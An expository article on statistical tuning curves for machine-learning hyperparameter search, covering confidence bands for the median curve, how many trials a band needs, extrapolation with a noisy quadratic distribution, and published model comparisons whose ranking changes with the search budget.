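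The middle term is the probability that the best of $n$ trials scores at most $y$. If the bounds on $F$ hold, these bounds hold for every $n$, so the chance of error for the whole curve is no greater than for $F$.

Finally they read off the median, which is the score at which $F(y)^n$ reaches one half. The curve's upper limit at $n$ is the lowest observed score for which $L(y)^n$ is at least one half, and its lower limit is defined the same way using $H(y)^n$. The lower bound on $F$, $L$, gives the upper limit on the curve because a smaller $F$ means fewer trials have low scores. The guide to opda, the free software library that Lourie and colleagues wrote for this analysis, includes a warning about this swap.

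A simultaneous band contains the entire true curve with the stated probability. The bootstrap intervals in the coverage tests were pointwise, so each was meant to miss the true curve at its own budget 5% of the time. Even if they had worked as intended, at least one of them would have missed the curve in more than 5% of searches. The difference matters when a reader checks whether two curves cross, because she is comparing them at every budget.

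### A band from fifty trials

The simplest bounds on $F$ come from the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality. Let $\hat F(y)$ be the fraction of observed scores that are at most $y$. For any distribution, the largest gap between $\hat F$ and $F$ satisfies

$$P\left(\sup_y |\hat F(y) - F(y)| > \varepsilon\right) \le 2e^{-2B\varepsilon^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side to $\alpha$, the allowed probability of error, gives bounds at a constant distance above and below $\hat F$:

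$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2B}}$$

For a search of 50 trials and 95% confidence, $\varepsilon = \sqrt{(\ln 40)/100} \approx 0.192$. The median of the best of $n$ is the score at which $F$ equals $2^{-1/n}$. Its upper limit is therefore the lowest observed score with $\hat F$ at least $2^{-1/n} + 0.192$, and its lower limit is the lowest with $\hat F$ at least $2^{-1/n} - 0.192$. The table shows where these limits fall among the 50 scores, ranked from lowest to highest.

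| Budget $n$ | $2^{-1/n}$ | Lower limit | Estimated median | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 16th score | 25th score | 35th score |
| 2 | 0.707 | 26th score | 36th score | 45th score |
| 3 | 0.794 | 31st score | 40th score | 50th score |
| 4 | 0.841 | 33rd score | 43rd score | none |
| 10 | 0.933 | 38th score | 47th score | none |

At the best observed score, the lower bound on $F$ is $1 - 0.192 = 0.808$. Its cube is 0.527, which is above one half, but its fourth power is only 0.426. After 50 training runs, the band therefore has an informative upper limit only for budgets of one, two or three trials. For larger budgets, no observed score can serve as the upper limit, so the only limit left is the highest score the metric allows, such as an accuracy of 100%.

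The lower limit remains informative, but it never exceeds the 41st score, however large the budget. The upper bound on $F$ is already 1 at that score, and 1 raised to any power is still 1, so the nine best trials never raise the lower limit.

### Tighter bounds near the best score

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) bounds replace the inequality with the exact distribution of the largest gap, which is the same for every continuous $F$. For 50 trials, this reduces the half-width only from 0.192 to about 0.188, and the upper limit still ends at three trials.

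Both methods use bounds of constant width, although $\hat F$ is much less accurate in the middle of the distribution than at its ends. With 50 trials, the observed fraction at the true median of $F$ is off by more than 0.192 in about one search in 150. At the best observed score, the lower bound of 0.808 is wrong only when all 50 trials fall in the bottom 80.8% of the distribution, which happens about once in 43,000 searches. Nearly all of the constant-width band's allowed 5% error probability therefore comes from scores far from the top, although the top scores determine the tuning curve at larger budgets.

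DeStefano and Learned-Miller, in *A Probabilistic Upper Bound on Differential Entropy*, found the same pattern while looking for a bound on a distribution's entropy (a measure of its spread). They generated 10,000 samples of 100 values each and recorded which of the sorted values fell outside the DKW bounds. They argued that bounds that are as tight as possible everywhere should fail equally often everywhere, but the DKW bounds were looser than necessary near the ends.

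Their solution uses the fact that $F(X)$ is uniform between 0 and 1 for any continuous score $X$. Applying $F$ to the sorted scores therefore gives sorted uniform draws, and the value at the $i$-th lowest score has a known distribution:

$$F(X_{(i)}) \sim \text{Beta}(i,\; B+1-i)$$

For the best of 50 scores, this distribution has a mean of 0.98, and the probability of a value below 0.9 is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. Each sorted score gets an interval from its own beta distribution, narrow near the ends and wider in the middle. The researcher gives every interval the same small probability of missing, $\alpha'$, chosen so that all $B$ intervals hold at once with probability $1-\alpha$. Neighbouring sorted scores tend to be too high or too low together, so $\alpha'$ can be much larger than $\alpha/B$. In DeStefano and Learned-Miller's simulations, individual 99.9% intervals all held at once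 97% of the time.

Because $F$ never decreases, a lower bound on $F$ at one score also holds at every higher score, and an upper bound also holds at every lower score. This gives bounds between the sorted scores.

Lourie and colleagues call these the Learned-Miller-DeStefano (LD) bounds and recommend them for tuning curves. They replaced the original method's separate simulation for each candidate value of $\alpha'$ with a single simulation. They also chose intervals that cover the most probable region of each beta distribution, whereas the original intervals left equal probability above and below. On DeBERTaV3 results, the LD band was tighter than the DKW and KS bands over almost the entire curve, with samples of 6 trials and of 48. The opda documentation describes the equal-probability intervals as almost as tight and much faster to compute.

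### How many trials a band needs

Lourie and colleagues found that bounding the first $n$ points of the curve with the LD bounds at 80% confidence takes about $6.25n$ trials. They measured where the upper limit became uninformative for DeBERTaV3 samples of different sizes, and a straight line explained 99.95% of the variation. A search of 50 trials therefore bounds about eight points, whereas the DKW bounds would reach only four at the same confidence.

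The difference between DKW and LD grows quickly with the number of points to bound. The DKW half-width is inversely proportional to the square root of $B$, so bounding twice as many points with DKW takes about four times as many trials. Bounding the first 20 points at 80% confidence requires about 990 trials with DKW and 125 with LD.

A short calculation explains why the rule is nearly a straight line. An upper limit at $n$ is possible only if the best observed score is unlikely to lie below the true median of the best of $n$. All $B$ observed scores lie below that median with probability

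$$\left(2^{-1/n}\right)^B = 2^{-B/n}$$

which depends only on the ratio of $B$ to $n$. At 6.25 trials per point it is 1.3%, and this is approximately the value of $\alpha'$ that gives 80% confidence for the whole band. The formula does not involve $F$, so the rule should apply to any model with continuous scores, even though Lourie and colleagues measured it on only one. Higher confidence takes more trials. With DeStefano and Learned-Miller's $\alpha'$ of 0.1%, which gave them 97%, the same calculation requires about ten trials per point.

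By this rule, the 25-trial Reuters samples could bound only about the first four points of each curve at 80% confidence, but the estimated crossings were at 13 and 20 trials. Locating a crossing near 20 would take about 125 trials per model, and even that guarantees only that an upper limit exists there. The band's width also depends on the method being tuned. If many configurations score close to the best, $F$ rises steeply near the top and the band is narrow. A method that is hard to tune has a wider band from the same number of trials.

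In 2025, Lourie and colleagues computed bands from 48 trials each for a small language model, an image classifier and DeBERTaV3. The bands became uninformative after eight points, as the rule predicts. The researchers also computed alternative bands that extended further, by assuming a particular shape for the top of the score distribution.

### Exact coverage and its conditions

For continuous scores, the LD band contains the entire true median curve with exactly the stated probability, because it contains the curve if and only if the bounds on $F$ hold. If the bounds fail at some score $y$, then $y$ is the true median at the budget $n$ where $F(y)^n = 1/2$, and the band misses it there.

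This argument allows $n$ to be any positive number. All scores below the median of $F$ correspond to budgets of less than one trial, which have no practical meaning. If only whole-number budgets matter, the band is at least as reliable as stated and a little wider than necessary.

To check the coverage in practice, Lourie and colleagues ran 1,024 random trials each of DeBERTa and its successor DeBERTaV3 on MultiNLI, a task where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They fitted a smooth distribution to each set of scores, simulated 1,024 searches of 48 trials from it, and counted how often the band contained the whole true median curve. The measured coverage matched the stated confidence for both models. This test was stricter than the one the bootstrap intervals failed, because a band counted as a miss if it excluded the true curve at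 any budget.

The simulated scores were continuous by design, so the test doesn't cover ties. Real accuracies have ties, since a model can only get a whole number of validation examples right. The KS bounds are known to be conservative when there are ties, meaning they hold at least as often as stated. The paper's introduction makes the same claim for the recommended bands, but its limitations section leaves the question open for the LD bounds. The claim appears to be correct, because a score with ties can be treated as a rounded version of a hidden continuous score, and rounding doesn't break the inequalities between $L$, $F$ and $H$.

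Like the curve, the bands require independent trials from one distribution. Lourie and colleagues note that a researcher may still stop unpromising trials early if she sets the stopping thresholds before the search begins. The bands also treat the validation set and the search space as fixed. They measure how much the curve would change with new configurations and random seeds, but not with other data.

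### Why the median is easier to bound than the mean

Lourie and colleagues prefer the median curve partly because it is easier to interpret. Confidence bands are another reason to prefer it, because the median depends on a single point of the distribution, while the mean depends on all of it, including the part above the best observed score.

In the 50-trial illustration, the lower bound on $F$ allows up to 19% of single trials to score above the best observed score. For the best of three trials, the probability of exceeding that score could be as high as $1 - 0.808^3$, or about 47%. Because this is below 50%, the upper limit on the median at three trials is still the best observed score. The upper limit on the mean is calculated by placing all of this 47% at the highest score the metric permits, which adds about seven percentage points if the best observed accuracy is 0.85. For a metric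 with no highest value, the mean has no upper limit at any budget.

On DeBERTaV3, the median bands tightened quickly over the first part of the curve as the number of trials grew, while the mean bands stayed loose. The mean bands are also conservative rather than exact, because $F$ can leave its bounds at one point while the mean stays within its band.

The mean remains the natural choice for an organisation that will run many searches and cares about their total result. A user who runs one search and wants protection against bad luck may prefer a lower percentile. The same bounds work for any percentile, and opda can compute, for example, the score that 80% of searches reach. Bounding this curve also takes fewer trials. With the $\alpha'$ implied by the 6.25 rule, its upper limit needs about 2.7 trials per point.

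### Comparing DeBERTa and DeBERTaV3

Lourie and colleagues used the bands to compare DeBERTaV3 with DeBERTa on MultiNLI. They drew 48 of each model's 1,024 trials, a number a research team might realistically run, and plotted the median curves with 80% bands. DeBERTaV3 reached high accuracy within two to six trials, and its band lay entirely above DeBERTa's over part of the curve.

They concluded that DeBERTaV3 is better at all budgets, but 48 trials are too few to establish this. By their own rule, the upper limit of DeBERTa's band is informative for only about eight points, after which the bands must overlap. Using all 1,024 trials extends the informative range to about 160 points, and they report largely the same results.

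On one graphics card, a DeBERTa trial took nearly five hours on average and a DeBERTaV3 trial just over four. Running 48 trials of each therefore takes about 440 hours in total, and running 125 of each, enough to bound the first 20 points, would take about 1,140. That would be difficult for a team with one machine, but the trials can run in parallel.

To decide whether a difference between two curves is convincing, a reader might require that the bands not overlap. Lourie and colleagues consider this too strict and tentatively suggest three grades:

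| Evidence | Condition, over a non-trivial part of the curve |
|---|---|
| Weak | One method's band excludes the other's estimated curve |
| Fair | Each method's band excludes the other's estimated curve |
| Strong | The two bands do not overlap |

The comparison between the two DeBERTa models counts as strong evidence. A test of whether to tune the number of passes over the training data for DeBERTaV3 gave weak evidence. It compared searches that tried one to four passes with searches that kept the default of three, adjusting for the difference in computing time. Keeping the default did slightly better. With 245 trials the evidence was still weak and the difference small, though the larger sample showed that one or two passes were too few.

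The grades are a rule of thumb, and Lourie and colleagues didn't measure how often each one leads to a wrong conclusion. The grades also depend on the chosen confidence level. Moving from 80% to 50% narrows both bands, which can change the grade from weak to strong evidence without any new trials.

Each band also has its own chance of missing the true curve. If two searches are independent and each band has 80% confidence, both bands contain their true curves only 64% of the time. With three such bands, at least one misses 48.8% of the time, as Lourie and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper. A miss produces a wrong ranking only if it is large enough and favors the worse method, so wrong rankings are less common than misses. A researcher who wants 95% confidence in a comparison of two methods can give each band 97.5% confidence, but this requires more trials for every point of the curve.

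## Extending the curve beyond the trials that were run

A team that has run 50 trials may want to know what 100 would give, either to decide whether to continue or to compare its method with one that had a longer search. Neither V nor U can be used for this. U is defined only up to the number of trials the team ran. The formula for V still works beyond that point, but as $n$ grows it moves all the weight onto the best observed score, so its curve levels off there even if much better configurations exist.

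### Why extrapolation needs an assumption

For scores between 0 and 1, the 51st trial raises the expected best score by $\int F(y)^{50}(1-F(y))\,dy$, where $F$ is the cumulative distribution function of the scores. The integrand never exceeds 0.0073, so the extra trial adds at most 0.73 percentage points of accuracy on average, whatever the score distribution.

Running 50 more trials after the first 50 raises the expected best score by $\int (F(y)^{50} - F(y)^{100})\,dy$, which can be as high as 0.25. Suppose a method scores 1 on 1.4% of configurations and 0 on the rest. Its expected best rises from 0.50 after 50 trials to 0.75 after 100. A second method that scores 0 on every configuration gains nothing. About half of all 50-trial searches of the first method produce only zeros, and a researcher with such a result cannot tell from it which method she is tuning.

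Navon and Bronstein (2022), in *Random Search Hyper-Parameter Tuning*, estimated the gain from one extra trial without assuming anything about $F$. They put the observed score distribution into the integral and proved that, after $k$ trials, the error is at most $6\sqrt{\log k / k}$ with high probability. This bound is 1.68 for 50 trials, which exceeds the full range of accuracy (0 to 1), and it falls below 1 only after about 190 trials. They also concluded that even the best estimator has an error of about $1/k$. This is hard to reconcile with the gain itself, which never exceeds $0.37/k$ for scores between 0 and 1, so always guessing zero would have a smaller error.

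To extend the curve a long way, a researcher has to assume something about the shape of $F$ near the best scores. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and minima, offers general families of shapes. In 2025, Lourie and colleagues instead derived a specific shape from how a model's loss depends on its hyperparameters.

### How the loss rises around the best configuration

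Take a loss, where lower is better, and ignore random seeds for now. Let $g(x)$ be the loss of configuration $x$, and let $x_*$ be the best configuration, with loss $\alpha$. If $x_*$ lies inside the search space and $g$ is smooth, the slope at $x_*$ is zero in every direction. Close to $x_*$, the loss is then approximately quadratic:

$$g(x) \approx \alpha + \tfrac{1}{2}(x-x_*)^T H (x-x_*)$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction.

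With one hyperparameter and curvature $h$, the loss is within $\delta$ of the best wherever $x$ is within $\sqrt{2\delta/h}$ of $x_*$, so the width of this good interval grows as $\sqrt{\delta}$. With two hyperparameters, the good configurations fill an ellipse whose width and height both grow as $\sqrt{\delta}$, so its area grows as $\delta$. If the loss curves in $\gamma$ independent directions, the volume of the good region grows as $\delta^{\gamma/2}$.

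Random search draws configurations from a probability density that is nearly constant across a small enough region. The share of trials that land in the good region is therefore proportional to its volume:

$$F(y) \propto (y-\alpha)^{\gamma/2}$$

Lourie and colleagues call $\gamma$ the effective number of hyperparameters. It can be lower than the number a researcher tunes, because some hyperparameters hardly affect the loss near the optimum and others can compensate for each other. For example, if the loss depended on the learning rate and batch size only through their ratio, those two would count as one.

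Writing $\beta$ for the loss at which the formula reaches 1 gives the quadratic distribution:

$$F(y) = \left(\frac{y-\alpha}{\beta-\alpha}\right)^{\gamma/2} \quad \text{for } \alpha \le y \le \beta$$

The formula describes only the best part of the score distribution, so $\beta$ need not be the worst loss a trial can produce. For accuracies, the shape is mirrored and $\beta$ is the best score. The uniform scores of methods A and B in the earlier illustration correspond to $\gamma = 2$.

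The theorem assumes a single best configuration inside the search space, a loss that curves in every direction around it, and a continuous search density. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that the loss rarely curves in every direction, since all their experiments had fewer effective hyperparameters than nominal ones. The result still holds if the loss is constant along the flat directions. It also holds with several equally good optima, because the volumes around them add up. If the optimum is at the edge of the search space, however, the loss can rise linearly from it. The width of the good interval then grows as $\delta$ instead of $\sqrt{\delta}$, so a single hyperparameter counts as two.

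### One effective hyperparameter and four

The effective number determines how quickly the tuning curve approaches the best possible loss. In their 2026 study of small language models, Lourie and colleagues derived the expected gap after $n$ trials from the quadratic distribution:

$$E[T_n] - \alpha = (\beta-\alpha)\,\Gamma\!\left(1+\tfrac{2}{\gamma}\right)\frac{\Gamma(n+1)}{\Gamma(n+1+2/\gamma)}$$

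where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For $\gamma = 1$ the gap is $2(\beta-\alpha)/((n+1)(n+2))$. For large $n$ and any $\gamma$, it shrinks in proportion to $n^{-2/\gamma}$.

Suppose the error rates of two methods both follow quadratic distributions between 10% and 30%, and that one method has a single effective hyperparameter and the other has four.

| Trials $n$ | Expected lowest error, $\gamma = 1$ | Expected lowest error, $\gamma = 4$ |
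|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7% | 23.3% |
| 2 | 13.3% | 20.7% |
| 5 | 11.0% | 17.4% |
| 10 | 10.3% | 15.4% |
| 20 | 10.1% | 13.9% |
| 50 | 10.0% | 12.5% |
| 100 | 10.0% | 11.8% |

Doubling a large budget divides the remaining gap by four for the first method but only by about 1.4 for the second. The second method needs about 3,420 trials to match what the first achieves in 10. Similarly, Lourie and colleagues report that 100 trials with two effective hyperparameters leave the same gap as 14 trials with one or 858 with three.

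The second method's curve also looks flat long before it nears its best. Its 21st trial lowers the expected error by only 0.09 points, although 3.9 points of possible improvement remain. If its range instead ran from 9% to 29%, so that its best configuration was one point better than the first method's, it would overtake the first method only at 314 trials. A team that compared the methods after 50 trials would choose the first one, and would need extrapolation to suspect that a much longer search could reverse the choice.

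### Adding random-seed noise

Training the same configuration twice with different random seeds gives two different scores. Lourie and colleagues assume that each score is the configuration's average loss plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, which is the same for all good configurations. If the average losses follow a quadratic distribution, the observed scores then follow what they call a noisy quadratic distribution, which has four parameters:

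| Parameter | Meaning when lower scores are better |
|---|---|
| $\alpha$ | Average loss of the best configuration |
| $\beta$ | How closely scores concentrate near the best; closer to $\alpha$ means more good configurations |
| $\gamma$ | Effective number of hyperparameters |
| $\sigma$ | Size of the variation between random seeds |

To find the chance that a trial scores at most $y$, take each possible noise value $e$, compute the chance that the average loss is at most $y - e$, and average over the noise. This gives

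$$F(y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{y-\beta}{\sigma}\right) + \int_0^1 v^{\gamma/2}\,p(v)\,dv$$

where $\Phi$ is the distribution function of the standard normal and $p$ is a normal density with mean $(y-\alpha)/(\beta-\alpha)$ and standard deviation $\sigma/(\beta-\alpha)$. The first term covers noise values for which $y-e$ is above $\beta$, so that every average loss is low enough. The integral generally needs a computer, and the opda library evaluates it.

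With noise, a search can produce scores below $\alpha$. For ResNet18, an image classifier, Lourie and colleagues measured a $\sigma$ of about 0.12 percentage points of error. A researcher who trained its best configuration 50 times should expect a lowest error about 0.27 points below that configuration's average. Because of this selection bias, the tuning curve keeps falling slowly past $\alpha$, although no configuration is that good on average. The estimate of $\alpha$ is therefore a better measure of how good a method can become than the far end of the extrapolated curve.

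The formula for the expected gap leaves this noise out, but it remains a reasonable guide while the gap is much larger than $\sigma$. In the illustration above, the method with one effective hyperparameter has a gap of 0.09 points after 20 trials, so with ResNet18's noise its later improvements would mostly be due to luck.

### Tests with 1,024 configurations

The usefulness of this distribution depends on how much of the search space the quadratic shape covers. Lourie and colleagues tested whether real scores follow the distribution on three tasks, with 1,024 random configurations for each. They pretrained a 33-million-parameter version of the language model Llama on web text, tuning six hyperparameters. For DeBERTaV3, they reused their earlier results on MultiNLI, with five hyperparameters. They also trained ResNet18 to classify ImageNet photographs, tuning eight hyperparameters.

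In each case they looked for the loosest threshold below which a noisy quadratic matched the observed scores. They call the region below it the asymptotic regime. This regime contained 44% of the Llama trials, 57% of the DeBERTaV3 trials and 34% of the ResNet18 trials. The fitted curves stayed within the 95% confidence bands.

These shares are large enough to cover almost the whole tuning curve. The median lowest error of two trials lies at the 29th percentile of the scores, counting from the best, so a regime that contains 34% of the trials describes the median curve from the second trial onwards. It doesn't describe the first point, because a user who tries one random configuration can easily draw a bad one, and the quadratic shape doesn't apply to bad configurations.

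The close fit is weaker evidence than it might seem, because the researchers chose the threshold by eye and fitted all four parameters to the same scores that they then compared with the curve. It helps that the same shape appeared for every other model they tested. They used one search space for three ImageNet classifiers and found regimes of 18% for AlexNet (an older network), 36% for ResNet18 and 20% for the newer ConvNext Tiny. DeBERTa's regime was 54%. The curve fitted ConvNext Tiny well even though the training recipe was too short for that model, which reached 74.9% accuracy compared with the 82.1% its developers had reported.

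The estimated effective number of hyperparameters was two for all three ImageNet classifiers, which each had seven hyperparameters in this comparison, and one for both DeBERTa models, which had five. Lourie and colleagues suggest that the effective number depends more on the search space than on the architecture, though five models and two search spaces are not much to generalise from. If they are right, two methods tuned over the same hyperparameters would approach their best scores at similar rates.

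They also tested whether the noise is normally distributed and constant in size. They ranked the ResNet18 configurations by error rate, picked eight at equal intervals from the worst eighth to the very best, and retrained each one 128 times. Scores from the worst of the eight were clearly not normally distributed, but scores from each of the other seven were close to normal. The noise was larger for bad configurations and became constant from the third-worst onwards, well before the asymptotic regime. Both assumptions therefore held in that regime, where the theory depends on them, though only three of the eight configurations lay inside it and all eight came from one model.

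Earlier work explains why the worst configurations are irregular. As Lourie and colleagues mention, Sohl-Dickstein found fractal-like patterns at the boundary between hyperparameters where training succeeds and those where it fails. The simple shape holds only near the optimum, and few trials land there when most of the search space produces failed training runs.

### Extrapolating from 48 trials

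Few teams can run 1,024 trials, so Lourie and colleagues also drew 48 of the trials for each task and tried to predict the rest of the curve. They plotted the 48 scores, chose the threshold by eye, and fitted the noisy quadratic to the scores beyond it.

The fitted curves were mostly smoother versions of the estimates that make no assumption about shape. When the 48 trials were unrepresentative, both were wrong in the same direction. Fitting a formula doesn't add information about untried configurations, and a search that missed the best region gives a poor estimate of $\alpha$.

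The confidence bands improved much more. The researchers started with the distribution-free band around $F$ and searched a large grid of parameter values for every noisy quadratic that stayed inside that band. The curves of these distributions make up the new band, which continued past 48 trials instead of ending at eight because a noisy quadratic can't improve sharply beyond the observed scores without changing shape among them. The new band contained the true curve in every case where the distribution-free band did.

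That success comes from only one sample of 48 trials for each of three tasks. Measuring how often the extrapolated bands contain the true curve would require repeating the procedure on many samples, as the same group had done for its distribution-free bands. The stated confidence also depends on the assumed shape and on a threshold chosen by looking at the scores. If the regimes measured on all the trials are right, only about 16 to 27 of the 48 scores in a sample fall inside them, and four parameters have to be estimated from those.

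### Model size and tuning difficulty

The 2025 experiments fitted each model separately. In 2026, Lourie and colleagues studied how the results change as language models grow from 4 million to 268 million parameters. In their study, only 256 configurations per model size gave an accurate scaling law, which they attribute to how sensitive small models are to their hyperparameters. They tuned seven hyperparameters, including the learning rate, batch size and weight decay, and ran between 826 and 934 trials at each size up to 34 million parameters, 128 at 67 and 134 million, and 64 at 268 million.

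As model size increased, near-optimal configurations became more common, as described earlier, and the estimated effective number of hyperparameters fell to one. A larger share of good configurations doesn't by itself imply a lower effective number, because a smaller $\beta - \alpha$ could also produce it. The distinction matters to a researcher who wants to get closer to the best loss than 0.1 bits per character. Suppose, roughly as Lourie and colleagues do when they plan experiments, that the effective number is two at 4 million parameters and one at 134 million. Halving the tolerance to 0.05 then cuts the smaller model's share of good configurations from 7.9% to about 4%, but the larger model's only from 28.1% to about 20%. Under the rule for random search, a 95% chance of getting that close takes 75 trials for the smaller model and 14 for the larger, compared with 37 and 10 at the wider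 tolerance.

The estimate of exactly one may only mean that the fit reached its lower limit, because the researchers didn't allow values below one. The share of scores they fitted also varied with model size. For fully trained models, it was 8% at 4 million parameters and 50% at 134 and 268 million, which leaves 32 scores at the largest size. Part of the trend could therefore come from how far into the distribution each fit reached. Every trial used the same random seeds, so the experiment doesn't show how much the results would change with other seeds.

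It is also unclear how the fall in the effective number with model size fits with the 2025 finding that this number was the same across architectures. Lourie and colleagues call the combination counter-intuitive and suggest that other ways of scaling the hyperparameters might give a different trend. They tried to predict how the loss surface changes with size by combining the quadratic shape with a scaling law, but did not succeed consistently. Researchers therefore can't calculate a large model's tuning curve from one fitted to a small model.

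Some methods also reach the quadratic shape much later than others. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, contain normalisation layers that keep their internal values in a workable range. The original design (post-norm) places these layers after each block's output joins the main path, while most current models (pre-norm) place them before the block. In the 2026 study, the quadratic shape covered 50% of the pre-norm trials at 134 million parameters but only 10% of the post-norm trials. Many post-norm configurations clustered around a second, worse level of loss. In a 48-trial search of a post-norm model, only about five scores would fall in the useful region, and a researcher could easily fit the curve to the wrong cluster.

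### Applying the results to safety training

The 2026 results concern pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts ordinary text. Lourie and colleagues argue that models with equal loss have equal capabilities, but only if they were trained on the same data. Safety training uses different data and usually targets a different score, such as the share of harmful requests that a model answers. The fine-tuning in the 2025 tests was for text classification. Neither study shows that safety methods become easier to tune in larger models, or that the tuning curves for these methods can be extrapolated.

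Some safety papers contain partial evidence about how sensitive results are to hyperparameters. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) describes a variant of direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The variant's results varied greatly across five learning rates but stayed stable across four values of another hyperparameter, as one would expect if few hyperparameters matter. However, varying one hyperparameter at a time can't reveal interactions between them, and five learning rates spread over a hundredfold range show little about how performance changes near the best one.

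*Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) reports a larger search, with all 108 combinations of chosen learning rates, numbers of passes and batch sizes. The researchers scored each resulting model on unsafe answers and on refusals of harmless requests. The grid has at most six values of any one hyperparameter, so measuring how the share of good configurations shrinks as the tolerance gets smaller would require independent random draws instead.

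Safety scores can also break the quadratic assumption in a way that pretraining loss doesn't, because a model can't give fewer than zero unsafe answers. If 20% of configurations reach zero on a benchmark, the good region never shrinks below that 20%, however small the tolerance, and no quadratic distribution fits. Extrapolation would then be unnecessary, since ten random trials would have an 89% chance of reaching zero at least once. When few or no configurations reach zero, the quadratic shape might hold. A safety team could check by running a few hundred random trials on a small model, fitting the curve to 48 of them and comparing its prediction with the rest.

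## Model comparisons whose winner depends on the search budget

In the illustration of methods A and B, the winner changed at three trials because method B's scores had a wider range. Researchers have looked for such changes in real comparisons, usually by repeating or reanalysing a published experiment and plotting the tuning curves. Some rankings reversed, some leads shrank, and some methods stayed ahead at every budget.

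### Text classifiers and word embeddings

*Show Your Work* tested several language models that predate large language models. Dodge and colleagues began with a result specialists already accepted, that logistic regression does reasonably well with little tuning and a well-tuned convolutional network does better. They ran 50 random trials of each on the five-point sentiment task. Logistic regression led until the curves crossed near ten trials. The network's best accuracy in 50 trials was 40.5%, slightly above logistic regression's 39.8%.

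The network's slow start is probably due partly to its search space. The search drew learning rates between 0.000001 and 0.1, and the best trial used 0.0008. Rates near either end of that range tend to train a network badly, which lowers the early part of its curve.

Dodge and colleagues shaded one standard deviation on either side of each curve, and the shaded areas overlap. The shading shows how much the best score of $n$ trials varies from one search to another, so it isn't a confidence band. By the rule of 6.25 trials per point, locating a crossing near ten takes about 63 trials, so 50 were slightly too few.

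The next comparison measured the budget in hours. It covered three versions of a network trained to rate film reviews as positive or negative. The first used only GloVe's fixed word vectors, the second added the context-dependent ELMo with its weights frozen, and the third added ELMo but continued to train its weights on the reviews. Peters, Ruder and Smith had recently concluded that freezing ELMo works better than training it further.

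Dodge and colleagues ran 50 trials of each version. GloVe alone was best for budgets under 2 hours, frozen ELMo between about 6 hours and 1 day, and ELMo with further training for much larger budgets, such as 10 days. The published conclusion therefore held for a one-day search but reversed for a much longer one.

GloVe's early lead comes mostly from its shorter trials. A GloVe trial took 27 minutes on average and a frozen-ELMo trial took 1 hour and 54 minutes, so two hours is enough for four GloVe trials but only one with frozen ELMo. When Tang and colleagues counted trials instead of hours for a similar pair of models, ELMo led at every budget. The ten-day result is less certain because the 50 frozen-ELMo trials took only about four days in total, so comparing the versions at ten days assumes that the frozen version's curve had already levelled off. The plot also shows no measure of variation.

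### Budgets that match published scores

Dodge and colleagues also used tuning curves to estimate how many random trials each of four models needs to match its originally reported score on SciTail, a dataset that tests whether one sentence follows from another. Khot and colleagues introduced the dataset in 2018 with their model, DGEM, and reported that DGEM outperformed the other three.

DGEM needed about 20 random trials to match its published accuracy, while the simplest baseline, which measures word overlap between the two sentences, needed about two. The original comparison may therefore have compared a well-tuned new model with lightly tuned baselines. With large budgets, all four models did substantially better than their published scores. The best model also changed with the budget, although the three neural models stayed close together. The plot doesn't show variation, so readers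 can't tell whether these changes are due to chance.

The estimates of 2 and 20 trials also depend on a guess about the search space. Khot and colleagues did not report how they chose their hyperparameters, so Dodge and colleagues searched wide ranges around the settings in the public code. They acknowledge that other ranges could give different results.

BiDAF, a model that answers questions about a passage of text, needed many more trials. When Dodge and colleagues tested it on the SQuAD dataset, its expected score matched the published one only after about 55 trials, or 18 days on one graphics card. They tested no rival model, so the experiment can't show whether a ranking changes with the budget. In their introduction, they describe the 18 days as an estimate of what BiDAF's developers had used, but their discussion of the experiment is more cautious and better supported. There, they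 suspect that the developers tuned the model extensively by hand, guided by prior intuition, which could take more or fewer runs than random search.

### When every trial means running a policy

In these experiments, a trial uses only computing time, but in offline reinforcement learning a trial can mean letting an untested system act in the real world. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions, from a fixed recording of earlier behaviour. Researchers can train many policies from one recording, but the most direct way to evaluate a policy is to run it. *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (Kurenkov and Kolesnikov, 2021) therefore defines the budget as the number of policies run in the environment.

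They reanalysed results that Qin and colleagues had published for simulated robots. The table shows the expected best return (total reward) on the Hopper task. Behavioural cloning imitates the recorded actions, and the other four algorithms try to improve on them.

| Policies run | Behavioural cloning | CQL | PLAS | CRR | BREMEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,794 | 1,773 | 1,475 | 1,013 | 883 |
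| 2 | 2,057 | 1,954 | 1,833 | 1,339 | 1,148 |
| 3 | 2,179 | 2,072 | 1,996 | 1,477 | 1,318 |
| 4 | – | 2,161 | 2,096 | 1,545 | 1,439 |
| 8 | – | 2,391 | 2,316 | 1,636 | 1,691 |
| 15 | – | 2,603 | 2,507 | – | – |
| 30 | – | 2,832 | – | – | – |

CQL's best run scores 2,832 and behavioural cloning's scores 2,179, but CQL's is the best of 30 configurations and behavioural cloning's is the best of three. When the two are compared at the same number of policies, behavioural cloning leads at every budget for which it has data. The order of CRR and BREMEN also reverses somewhere between four and eight policies.

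Behavioural cloning leads by 21 points at one policy, but its three configurations scored about 1,390, 1,813 and 2,179, as inferred from the table. With scores this far apart, the lead means little unless those three configurations are the whole search space.

The ranking at three policies also depends on the choice of estimator. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov describe the plug-in estimator V, but when the budget equals the number of configurations, their table gives exactly the best observed score, which is true of U and not of V. V can be calculated from the table, because three draws with replacement produce three, two or one different policies with known probabilities. At three policies, V is about 2,055 for behavioural cloning and 2,060 for CQL, which is practically a tie.

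The other robot tasks also had reversals. On Walker-2d, CQL was better than PLAS until about 9 or 10 policies, and then PLAS was better. On another task, BCQ was best up to the 13 configurations that Qin and colleagues had tried for it, and PLAS was better from 14 onwards.

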